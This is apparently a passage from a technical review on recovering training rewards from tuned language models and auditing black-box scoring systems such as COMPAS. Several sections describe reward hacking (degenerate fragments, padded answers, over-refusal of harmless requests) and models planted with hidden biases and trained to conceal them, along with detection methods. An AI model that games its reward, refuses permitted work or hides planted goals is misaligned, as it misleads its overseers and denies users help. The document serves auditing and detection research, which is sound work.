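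The objection holds for the exact log ratio, but it is weaker against a reward function with a restricted form. A weighted sum of a few features can't restate every change in a language model's behaviour, so if it predicts the change on new prompts, the analyst has learned that a short description covers most of the change. The objection gets stronger as the reward function becomes more flexible, because the function comes closer to just restating the change.

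There is also evidence that a model's log ratio can be a poor guide to its developers' goal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula above to tune a model on human preferences without a separate reward model, so the log ratio itself serves as the reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares such rewards with ordinary reward models trained on the same data. The log-ratio rewards relied more on superficial cues from particular tokens and often did worse on new data, especially when the wording changed. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had already found a similar weakness. The log ratio can still be accurate as an account of the model. If it gives high scores to bad answers that contain the right words, tuning has made the model more likely to give those answers.

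### Recovering a toxicity reward from small models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) began with a toy problem. They trained a 70-million-parameter model, Pythia 70M, to complete sentences of the form "The (something) is (adjective)". The reward was about 0.5 for a pleasant adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one. Before tuning on this reward, 151 of the model's 500 completions were toxic, and afterwards none were. The reward they inferred correctly identified 90% of the non-toxic examples, and 75% of the examples it classified as non-toxic were in fact non-toxic.

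For the main experiment, they tuned Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The inferred reward was a single linear layer on top of the frozen base model. They fitted it with a maximum-margin loss that pushes the scores of non-toxic text above those of toxic text and penalises a pair more heavily when the toxic text scores higher.

The paper reports that the inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 84% accuracy for the 70M model and 89% for the 410M model, but its breakdown of the errors implies lower figures of about 75% and 85%. The 70M reward recognised 99.2% of the non-toxic comments in the test set but only half of the toxic ones.

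These figures measure agreement with human labels, but the aim was to recover the hidden reward model. The 410M reward matched the hidden reward model's classification on 72.0% of test comments. A failed reward from another run, which classified every comment as non-toxic, matched the hidden model on 64.2%. The 410M reward scores only about 0.22 on Burger's skill scale when that constant guess is the reference.

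The inferred reward matched the human labels better than it matched the function it was supposed to recover, probably because of the training data. The examples came from Jigsaw, a public set of comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and the non-toxic comments stood in for the output of a perfectly tuned model. Joselowitz and colleagues had in effect trained a toxicity classifier. In 14.6% of test cases, the 410M reward was right where the hidden reward model was wrong. They count this as a strength, which it is for a classifier, but each of those cases is an error in reconstructing the hidden reward.

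They also edited comments to see how the scores changed. One comment told someone to stop editing a Wikipedia page and ended with an insult. Removing the insult raised the hidden reward model's score from 1.28 to 4.13. The 70M reward barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.39. The 410M reward rose from −8.74 to −2.27, so it responded to the insult but still scored the harmless version negatively. Such edits test a reconstruction better than accuracy does because they show what each function responds to.

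The inference failed when the tuning had gone badly. In one run, tuning left the toxicity of the 70M model's text almost unchanged. The reward inferred from that run gave toxic and non-toxic comments nearly the same average score, 406 and 407, and its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to detect poor tuning, although measuring the toxicity of the model's text before and after tuning would be simpler. The failed reward also looked very robust when they added random noise to its scores, but only because the scores were too large for the noise to matter.

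The 70M experiment also produced many rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the training data. Eight of these classified about equally well, yet some gave large negative scores to toxic comments and others gave large positive scores to harmless ones. The researchers welcome this variety as a range of human preferences from which a developer can choose. But the tuned model had trained on one reward, and the differences between the eight come from when the fitting stopped, so they are better seen as uncertainty about what that reward was.

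The inferred reward is also not easy to interpret. Joselowitz and colleagues used unnamed numbers from inside the language model as features, although they describe a linear reward as interpretable because each weight belongs to a meaningful feature.

### A range of rewards that narrows

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, uses Bayesian IRL to represent the uncertainty as a probability distribution over reward functions. The team tuned models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters against a toxicity classifier. For each prompt, they collected a short continuation from the tuned model and one from the base model, so this time the data came from the models they wanted to explain.

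The reward is again a weighted sum of features from the frozen language model. The probability that the tuned model's continuation y⁺ beats the base model's continuation y⁻ is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)))),

where α is a fixed constant. This is the formula for guessing which model wrote which answer, with α in place of 1/β.

| Hidden reward | Model | Picks the tuned model's answer | AUROC on single texts |
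| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Low toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 0.70 |

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random good example above a random bad one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Size helped with toxicity but hardly with helpfulness, which is vaguer and probably harder to express as a weighted sum. The accuracy of about 73% on helpfulness is hard to judge without knowing how often the true reward would have picked the tuned model's answer from the same pairs.

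Bou and colleagues divided the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the distribution's spread by the log determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the range of plausible rewards shrinks. For the 1B model, it was −196 with one round and −897 after five. They take this as evidence that the method had removed much of the ambiguity. Accuracy on the pairs was 76.0% with one round and 75.2% after five, so the narrower distribution was no better at telling the two models apart.

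The narrowing is also smaller than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each number, a fall from −196 to −897 means the standard deviation of a typical weight shrank by about 16%.

A Bayesian distribution narrows as data arrive, whether or not the true answer is among the candidates. The approximation that Bou and colleagues used can make it too narrow, because it treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent. This overconfidence is greatest where the reward is most ambiguous. Suppose two features are strongly correlated, as income and postcode are. The data then fix their total effect but hardly constrain how it divides between them. If the errors in the two weights have a correlation of −0.95, the approximation will give less than a third of the true standard deviation for each.

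The remaining uncertainty in the inferred reward was still useful for detecting unusual text. When irrelevant keywords were inserted into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward identified the resulting text with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.56 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with how far a text lay from the training data. This is not very surprising, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their averages. The variance is a reasonable way to flag unusual text, but it would not catch a misleading cue that was common in the training data, since text with that cue would look normal.

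### A closer match with a larger reward network

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) drop the restriction to weighted sums and use a separate neural network with 98 million parameters as the reward function. For each prompt, the network learns to distinguish one answer by the tuned model from four by the base model. They prove that this determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

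They tuned Llama-2-7B separately on five public reward models and compared each inferred reward with the one they had hidden. The rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results table shows it as the highest of the five.) The two rewards ranked the same answer higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. About 90% of the answers in the top tenth under one reward were also in the top tenth under the other. This overlap matters because a flaw in a reward model does the most damage among the answers it scores highest.

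Of the three studies, this one provides the most direct evidence that behaviour can reveal a training reward. It needed a lot of data, with the correlation rising from 0.79 for 5,000 pairs of answers to 0.89 for 50,000, then not improving further at 100,000. A smaller reward network, with 24 million parameters, reached only 0.78, while one with 210 million did no better than the standard size.

The improvement from 24 to 98 million parameters strengthens the restatement objection. A network that large can represent a change in behaviour in great detail, but nobody can read it, so Beigi and colleagues need a further step before the reward explains anything to a person.

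*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) instead uses only eight features with names or a plain meaning, including helpfulness, harmlessness, length and the mix of topics. The experiment had no hidden reward to recover. The method learns what distinguishes demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or for children from another language model's answers. A function of the eight features and their combinations told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children.

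They then used the same function to choose the best of 16 answers from the second model. A judge preferred its choice to a random answer in only 58.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. Telling two sources apart is therefore much easier than ranking answers from one source. They suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much. The list of eight qualities may also have left out the ones that separate good answers from mediocre ones.

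### Retraining as a test of an inferred reward

All three studies that hid a reward also tested the inferred reward by tuning the base model on it and checking whether the resulting model behaved like the original tuned model.

Joselowitz and colleagues measured the probability that each model would continue a prompt with toxic text.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on hidden reward | Tuned on inferred reward | Tuned on a reward inferred after poor tuning |
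| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The inferred reward did as well as the hidden one on both models. This is a weak test for the 410M model because the hidden reward had barely reduced its toxicity. The 70M result is more impressive, but a reward that had learned about toxicity from Jigsaw's labels would have passed too.

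When Bou and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the average reward from the first round, the model answered some prompts with fragments such as "Edit. And". This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task. Tuning on rewards from the second round onwards produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as tuning on the hidden reward did.

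Fragments like these are very different from the continuations Bou and colleagues used to fit the reward. Tuning favors whatever scores highest, so it soon produces answers that neither model would have given. The inferred reward is only a guess for such answers, and tuning tends to find the ones it scores wrongly. Wiliński and colleagues guard against this by refitting their reward to the model's latest answers as tuning proceeds.

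Beigi and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. With GPT-4 as the judge, models tuned on their five inferred rewards won between 45.8% and 49.2% of comparisons with the original tuned models, where 50% would be an even split. They also compared their method with two ways of copying a tuned model without a separate reward function.

| Model | KL distance from tuned model | Score on hidden reward | Win rate against tuned model |
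| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the tuned model's answers | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Tuned on the inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO, preferring the tuned model's answers | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The inferred reward recovered about 94% of the gain on the hidden reward. By KL distance, though, the retrained model moved only about halfway from the base model to the tuned one, so the retrained and tuned models may differ in ways that neither the hidden reward nor GPT-4 detected. DPO came closer to the tuned model on every measure. Beigi and colleagues expected this and don't claim to beat DPO, because they want a reward they can break into parts. But the DPO result shows that an analyst can reproduce a tuned model's behaviour very well without writing down any explanation of it.

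Successful retraining also doesn't show which of several equivalent rewards is correct, such as rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt. These constants don't matter for single answers, but they would matter for a chatbot that can steer a conversation, because its answers partly determine the next prompt and the constants could make some prompts more rewarding than others.

The exact log ratio, β log(π/π₀), would pass the retraining test perfectly, though it explains the least of any candidate reward. If an analyst used it as the reward, the formula for the best policy would return the tuned model, even if the developers stopped tuning early and the log ratio differs from the reward they used. Passing the test therefore shows that a reward captures the change in behaviour, but not that it was the training reward or that the model represents it as a goal. A reward that fails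 is missing something, or is wrong about answers the tuned model would never give.

### Using the inferred reward to find reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues wanted an explicit reward that they could inspect for signs of reward hacking. For example, reward models often score longer answers higher, so a model tuned on one may learn to pad its answers.

Their reward network ends in a linear layer, so anything that splits the layer's input into parts also splits the reward. They trained a sparse autoencoder on that input, which gives

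R(x, y) ≈ Σ ωᵢ fᵢ(x, y) + c.

Each fᵢ is the activity of one feature, and ωᵢ is how much that feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Few features are active for any one answer, so a reader can see which ones produced the answer's score.

To find the features behind hacking, they compared each feature's average contribution to the reward on known hacked answers with its usual contribution. They flagged a feature if it raised the reward on the hacked answers and its contribution there was more than two standard deviations above its usual level. Without this comparison, they might have flagged a feature for general helpfulness simply because it contributes a lot to every answer.

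For a model biased towards length, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o summarised the text that most strongly activated each one. Eight features related to wordy elaboration, six to restatement, five to needless caveats and three to padding with lists. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, the method flagged 19 features, mostly for stock refusals and hedging.

The flagged features' combined contribution also served to detect hacked answers. The table lists its AUROC alongside those of the reward model's own score and a simple rule for each type of hacking.

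| Type of hacking | Reward model's score | Simple rule | Flagged features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial reward with a known flaw | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The detector did best in every case, but it was trained on labelled examples and the two rivals used none. Beigi and colleagues say that the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of each type of hacking. An ordinary classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison. Someone must also know what the hacking looks like to label the examples, so the method can break down a known problem such as padding into its parts but can't detect a problem that nobody has thought of.

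The features belong to the inferred reward network, not to the language model it describes. A label such as "needless caveats" is GPT-4o's summary of a feature in an autoencoder. The autoencoder approximates the reward network, which in turn approximates the change in the language model's behaviour. Any of these steps could introduce an error.

Beigi and colleagues tested the flagged features by tuning the model again on a reward that subtracted the features' contribution instead of adding it. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. So the flagged features track over-refusal closely enough that subtracting their contribution reduces it without making the model refuse fewer harmful requests. This is better evidence than the labels, but it doesn't establish that the original tuned model computes anything like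 these features.

### Larger models and planted goals

None of the three recovery studies used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and the rewards to be recovered were ordinary ones, such as low toxicity. An auditor would worry more about a goal that someone had concealed in a large model.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, tested a related method on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they like recipes to contain chocolate. Those researchers had then trained the copy to hide these beliefs. In an earlier contest to uncover the 52 biases, not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

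Diff Mining uses nearly the same quantity as IRL, though it is not an IRL method. On ordinary web text, it computes how much tuning raised each token's *logit*, the raw score that a model converts into a probability, at each position. The difference in logits equals the log ratio of the token's probabilities under the tuned and original models, plus a constant shared by all tokens at that position. The method records the tokens whose logits rose most at each position and counts how often each token appears among them. About 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions of each are enough.

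The tokens with the highest counts related to at least a third of the 52 biases, although the text was unrelated to them. They included "chocolate" and the names of several programming languages and chemical elements. The top four were variants of "AI", which fits the common theme of the biases. Words for colours appeared when the text was in Spanish or a mixture of languages, because one of the biases was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour.

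The log ratio therefore carries traces of a planted belief even in a large model that was trained to conceal it. But a token is only a clue to the goal's topic. For example, one planted bias was that reward models penalise semicolons in JavaScript. The method produced the word "JavaScript", from which no auditor could work out the rest. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to them, and they recommend the method as a first step in an audit. The method also needs the logits of both the base and the tuned model, which an outsider often can't get.

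Planted goals are not always a reliable answer key. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. An auditor who found no hidden behaviour in one of the other six might well be right, but a benchmark scored against the documentation would count that finding as a miss.

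*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted three odd objectives, including promoting an invented dessert brand, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. They looked for internal features that a set of reference models could not account for, and found some that were about 5 to 22 times as active on text that showed the objective as on other text. When they suppressed these features strongly enough, the models stopped pursuing the planted objectives altogether. The researchers knew where to look because they had written the prompts to bring out each objective. Even so, the suppression test links each objective to features the model uses to produce its answers. The test requires access to the model's internals, so an analyst who has only the outputs cannot run it.

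## Audits of scoring systems in use

An auditor of a commercial system often can't look inside it or even send it inputs. She may still be able to get a file of past cases and their scores, because police forces, lenders and local authorities have released several such files. A student fitted to these scores can learn only from the combinations of facts in the file. If income and postcode were strongly associated among past applicants, the auditor can't separate their effects by having the system score invented applicants.

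### Two models of the same cases

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, proposed a method for this situation. The auditor needs each person's score, some recorded facts about them and what happened later. She then trains two additive models on the same records. One is a student of the scoring system. The other, the *outcome model*, learns to predict the true outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. For each feature i, she computes

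difference = student's curve hᵢ(xᵢ) − outcome model's curve hᵢ(xᵢ).

A positive difference means the system attaches more risk to that value than the outcomes justify. The student's curve alone could show that scores rise with past arrests, but not whether they rise too steeply. The subtraction makes sense because both models have the same form, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another.

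The two models also need a common scale. Chicago's police scored people from 0 to 500 on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The actual risk barely changed with the score below about 350, then rose sharply above it. In such cases, Tan and colleagues first transformed the score so that it had a linear relationship with the log-odds of the outcome.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on two systems with known inputs. One was a simple rule, proposed by other researchers, for guessing whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues applied the rule to 126,457 stops, and the student model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, with zero for every other feature. This was an easy test, because the rule is additive and all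 its inputs were in the data.

The Chicago file was a better test. It has 16 features, and the police say their score uses 8 of them. The student gave weight to those 8 and none to the rest, which include race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused features, so they contained information about who would be involved in a shooting. The student did not use that information, as expected if it was modeling the score rather than shootings.

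However, that file contained every feature the police said they used. If one had been missing, the student might have given its weight to a correlated feature that the police did not use, and neither test covers this possibility.

A flat curve for race doesn't rule out racial bias through other features, although Tan and colleagues argue that it does. If a bank's network decides by postcode and the data includes postcode, a good student model will put all the weight on postcode and none on race, even if the network declines far more people of one race.

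### What the students of COMPAS and Lending Club found

Tan and colleagues then audited two systems whose rules they did not know, the proprietary COMPAS score for the risk of reoffending and the risk rating of Lending Club, an online lender. The table gives each student's typical error in reproducing the recorded scores.

| System | Scale | Linear student | Additive student | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
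| Weapon rule | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.48 |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.02 |

An error of 2 on a ten-point scale is large. If COMPAS scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, always guessing the average would give an error of about 2.9, so the student would score only about 0.5 on Burger's skill scale.

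The COMPAS data came from Broward County in Florida. The student and the outcome model agreed about the effect of prior offences and about most ages. But at ages 18 and 19 the student predicted low risk, while the outcome model appeared to predict the highest risk for the young. The student also rated African Americans and women as riskier than the outcomes justified, and white people and men as less risky.

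Tan and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Only 3% of the people were aged 18 to 20 and only 19% were women, so the curves for these groups may be inaccurate. COMPAS may also be unable to represent how youth combines with other facts, such as the seriousness of the charge. The outcomes are an imperfect standard, because past discrimination may have affected them. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important error in the files on reoffending within two years, which would affect any outcome model fitted to them.

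The finding about women is the easiest to check without a student model. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* estimates that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. A score calculated without regard to sex would produce this pattern.

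In the outcome model for Lending Club, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later loans. This effect was much smaller in the student model. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club updated its ratings cautiously and with a delay. But the outcome model was trained on how the loans turned out, which nobody rating a loan in 2007 knew.

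### A test for missing features

An auditor who doesn't know a scoring rule also doesn't know whether her data include everything the rule uses. Suppose the score counts unemployment, which also predicts reoffending, but the data leave it out. The student will then tend to underestimate unemployed people's scores, and the outcome model will tend to underestimate the same people's risk.

Tan and colleagues tested this by measuring the correlation between the two models' errors. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, while none of the confidence intervals for the other three systems went above 0.03. The COMPAS file therefore probably lacks something that the score uses. Two other results support this conclusion. A random forest did no better than the additive student, although it can represent much more complicated rules. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error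 only from 2.00 to 1.98, so a shortage of examples was not the main problem.

The test detects only missing features that also predict the outcome. If COMPAS used a fact unrelated to reoffending, leaving that fact out would cause errors in the student but not in the outcome model, so the two models' errors would be uncorrelated. An auditor might most want to find such a feature, because it would change people's scores for no good reason.

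Errors in the data could also produce a positive result. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a sample of 400. If a person was matched to someone else's criminal record, both models would tend to make wrong predictions for that person.

### ProPublica's student and the effect of age

ProPublica had already fitted a student to the same scores. It used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict whether a defendant's score was higher than low. The features were race, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, whether the defendant reoffended within two years, and age band (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45).

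The weight for being black was 0.477. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score, other things being equal, but the size of the increase depends on the defendant. Take a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. The regression gives him a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is black, which is the 45% increase. With ten prior offences, the chances are 76% and 84%, an increase of 10%.

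Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that the weight on race may come from the way ProPublica handled age. To find out how COMPAS uses age, they started from its documentation, which describes the raw score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as history of violence. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, so an ordinary student model would have had the missing-feature problem.

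They avoided it by looking only at the lowest score at each age. According to the documentation, age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that can lower a score. The lowest scorer at a given age should therefore be someone first arrested at that age, with nothing on the subscales to raise the score. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lowest scores show the effect of age, whatever the missing items contain.

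These lowest scores fell quickly with age among the young and slowly among the old, whereas the documented formula would make them fall in a straight line. The table gives the curve that Rudin and colleagues fitted for the violence score, using data from 92 people.

| Age | Change in raw score per year |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 21.8 | −0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.5 | −0.070 |
| 34.5 to 47.9 | −0.040 |
| Over 47.9 | −0.026 |

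On this curve, the scores of an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old differ by about 0.92, almost as much as those of a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old. ProPublica's regression puts the first two in the same age band, with no distinction between them. If the black defendants in that band were younger on average than the white ones, the regression's estimate of the effect of race would include part of the effect of age.

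Rudin and colleagues also subtracted their age curve from the general score and trained models to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the typical error of a linear model only from 0.573 to 0.562, and that of their best model from 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once one accounts for age and criminal history.

The small change in error is weaker evidence than it seems. About half the defendants in ProPublica's regression were black. If race were unrelated to the other features, a gap of about 0.22 in the raw score between black defendants and everyone else would produce the linear model's improvement. On Rudin and colleagues' curve for the general score, an age difference of about four years changes the score by that much for defendants under 33. Such a gap could come from the missing answers about work and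 education, which are probably correlated with race, rather than from race itself.

### Replies and remaining disagreements

Northpointe had also criticised the regression, and ProPublica replied that it was looking for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other facts. This is a weaker claim than saying that COMPAS uses race. Missing features don't refute it, because black defendants could still get higher scores than white defendants with the same recorded facts, whatever the reason. The objection about age does apply, because ProPublica could have used exact ages.

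But the age bands probably don't explain the whole finding. Tan and colleagues' student had a flexible curve for age and still rated African Americans as riskier than the outcomes justified. Rudin and colleagues think this student had the right form but object that it too lacked many of COMPAS's inputs, so its curves could be badly wrong. The same objection applies to *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020), which fitted a student made of many small trees. Race shifted that student's output by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.01 when race was shuffled at random. This comparison makes chance an unlikely explanation, but missing features could still explain the result.

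ProPublica's best-known finding is that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. This finding does not depend on a student model. Rudin and colleagues answer that a model using only age would be just as unfair by that measure. The two sides disagree about what counts as unfair, which no student model of COMPAS could settle.

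Northpointe's reply to Rudin and colleagues is more informative about COMPAS itself. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the company as saying that the published formula was an informal description that did not cover transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues take this to mean that COMPAS may depend nonlinearly on age, as they had conjectured.

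Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and COMPAS scores. Their earlier finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history may therefore be partly due to using the wrong input.

Even the number of inputs COMPAS used was disputed. Critics often said it was 137, the number of items on the questionnaire. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, says that the risk score does not use most of these items. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26.

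When several students fit about equally well, an auditor can report the range of their answers. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures how much a model relies on a feature by

reliance = error after swapping the feature between people / original error,

so a value of 1 means no reliance. It then finds the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a chosen type that fit nearly as well as the best one. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) also considers a whole set of well-fitting students of COMPAS, and looks for statements about the importance of features on which they agree. Reporting a range is more honest than choosing one student, but if every student lacks the same input, they may all agree on a wrong answer.

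### A student of a medical-coding network

An auditor doesn't have this problem when the student receives everything the teacher does. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) fits a student to DR-CAML, a research network that reads hospital discharge summaries and gives a probability for each of 8,922 billing codes. The student has one linear model per code. Each model uses only how often each word appears in the summary, so a reader can look up the weight of any word. But the student cannot use word order, which DR-CAML can.

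The student was compared with linear models trained on the true codes. AUROC is averaged over all codes. F1 combines the share of a model's chosen codes that are correct with the share of the correct codes it chooses, and a perfect score is 1.

| Measure | Plain linear models | Student | DR-CAML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC against DR-CAML's decisions | 0.734 | 0.980 | – |
| F1 against DR-CAML's decisions | 0.353 | 0.416 | – |
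| AUROC against true codes | 0.596 | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| F1 against true codes | 0.278 | 0.326 | 0.536 |
| Share of top eight codes that are right | 54.7% | 48.3% | 70.1% |

The student ranks patients for a given code almost exactly as DR-CAML does, but is much worse at deciding which codes to give a patient. Wood-Doughty and colleagues think this is partly because the student's outputs are not proper probabilities, so a cut-off of 0.5 doesn't suit them. Rescaling the outputs might help, but the researchers left that for later work. For now, the student often doesn't assign a code that DR-CAML assigned. They suggest checking that the two models agree on a prediction before using the student to explain it.

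Wood-Doughty and colleagues describe these as tests of faithfulness, but the tests compare only outputs, so they measure fidelity and accuracy. The researchers did not check whether the words with large weights are the ones that affect DR-CAML's output, which they could have done by deleting those words and running DR-CAML again.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues also tested whether the explanations would seem plausible to a doctor. For each of 99 summaries, each method picked out a 14-word passage to justify a code. A clinician had rated such passages in an earlier study, but the record of which method produced each one was lost. So they trained a classifier to imitate the clinician, and it matched the clinician's ratings 67.2% of the time. The classifier rated 65 of the student's passages as informative, compared with 48 of DR-CAML's.

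With the classifier's uncertainty included, the ranges were 39 to 59 for the student and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML. These overlap, so the difference may not be real. Even if it is, a more convincing passage does not necessarily explain DR-CAML more accurately. The student may give more weight to obvious medical words that the network does not need.

### Recent uses of students in audits

Security-rating companies use secret formulas to score organisations on how well they protect their computers. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) also relies on recorded scores, fitting a student to those of one commercial platform to predict how much an organisation's score would improve if it fixed a given problem. The student is used partly to keep the formula secret, because exact scores for many possible fixes would reveal too much of it. The paper argues that good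 average accuracy is not enough and that users need to know when a prediction is unstable. This is especially important when predicting the effect of a change, which the bank's income student would have got wrong.

Querying the system helps, but the student may need many answers before it is useful. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) fitted a student to a classifier of hateful text and used it to estimate how much the classifier's performance differed between groups. The estimate matched the actual difference only after about 500 to 750 queries, so the researchers decided not to substitute the student for the classifier in their audits.

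An auditor who chooses her own queries also has to know who uses the system. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that a fairness estimate can be biased if she doesn't know the distribution of the platform's users. The income student's fidelity similarly depended on the choice of applicants. *P2NIA* proposes that platforms and auditors work together, which requires the platform's consent.

Language models may make such audits much cheaper. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model audited medical risk models, some with planted flaws, by sending them invented patients. A typical audit took 16 minutes. The language model's student models differed from the risk models by 0.126 in log-odds on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's. At a predicted risk of 50%, these differences amount to about 3 and 5 percentage points. The researchers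 built the risk models for the test and allowed free querying, so we can't infer from this result how well a language model would do with only a file of recorded scores.

### What an audit can show about a secret rule

Recorded scores are most useful for testing a specific claim about the scoring rule. If COMPAS were the weighted sum described in its documentation, the lowest scores at each age would form a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues found that they did not. This test did not require knowing the rest of the rule, but it did require assuming that, for most ages, the data included people with the lowest possible score for that age.

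An auditor can also show that a system gives different scores to groups of people who are alike in every recorded respect. This requires accurate records and a student model flexible enough to use them properly. ProPublica's model was not flexible enough, because it sorted ages into only three bands. A difference in scores is a good reason to demand an explanation from the company, but it doesn't show which inputs caused it, because the cause may be data the auditor never received.

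An auditor needs a file that contains all of a rule's inputs to say which ones it uses, and the Chicago file apparently did contain them all. When the rule is secret, only its owner can confirm that the file is complete. The missing-feature test can indicate that an input is missing, but a negative result doesn't guarantee that the file has them all.

Field audits are least useful to a person who wants to challenge a single score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018, preprint) describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after a mistake in the data behind his COMPAS score. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed the score. He could not have shown this with a student model whose typical error was two points out of ten, but anyone with the formula could have corrected the entry and recalculated the score.

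## Studies of whether people can predict the system better

Glenn Rodríguez had no way to predict what COMPAS would have done with his corrected data. An explanation that let him predict this would have helped him, regardless of how the system worked internally. Researchers test for this kind of help by measuring simulatability, which is how well people can predict a system's decisions. In a typical test, participants study some of a system's past decisions and then predict its decisions on new cases. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the system's decision, even if that decision is wrong. The researchers compare people who saw explanations with people who saw none, or the same people before and after seeing explanations.

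### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

An explanation can reveal the system's output, so participants tested on the same case may answer correctly without learning how the system treats other cases. For example, participants who read that an applicant's income was too low will guess that the bank's network declined the application. LIME's explanations often include the predicted probability itself. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that three earlier studies tested participants on the same cases they had explained. Hase and Bansal used different cases for the test, so participants had to apply what they had learned to new ones.

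Participants can also score well by ignoring the system and working out the right answer. If the bank's network is right about 80% of applicants, someone who always knew which applicants would repay would match its predictions 80% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, and told participants this.

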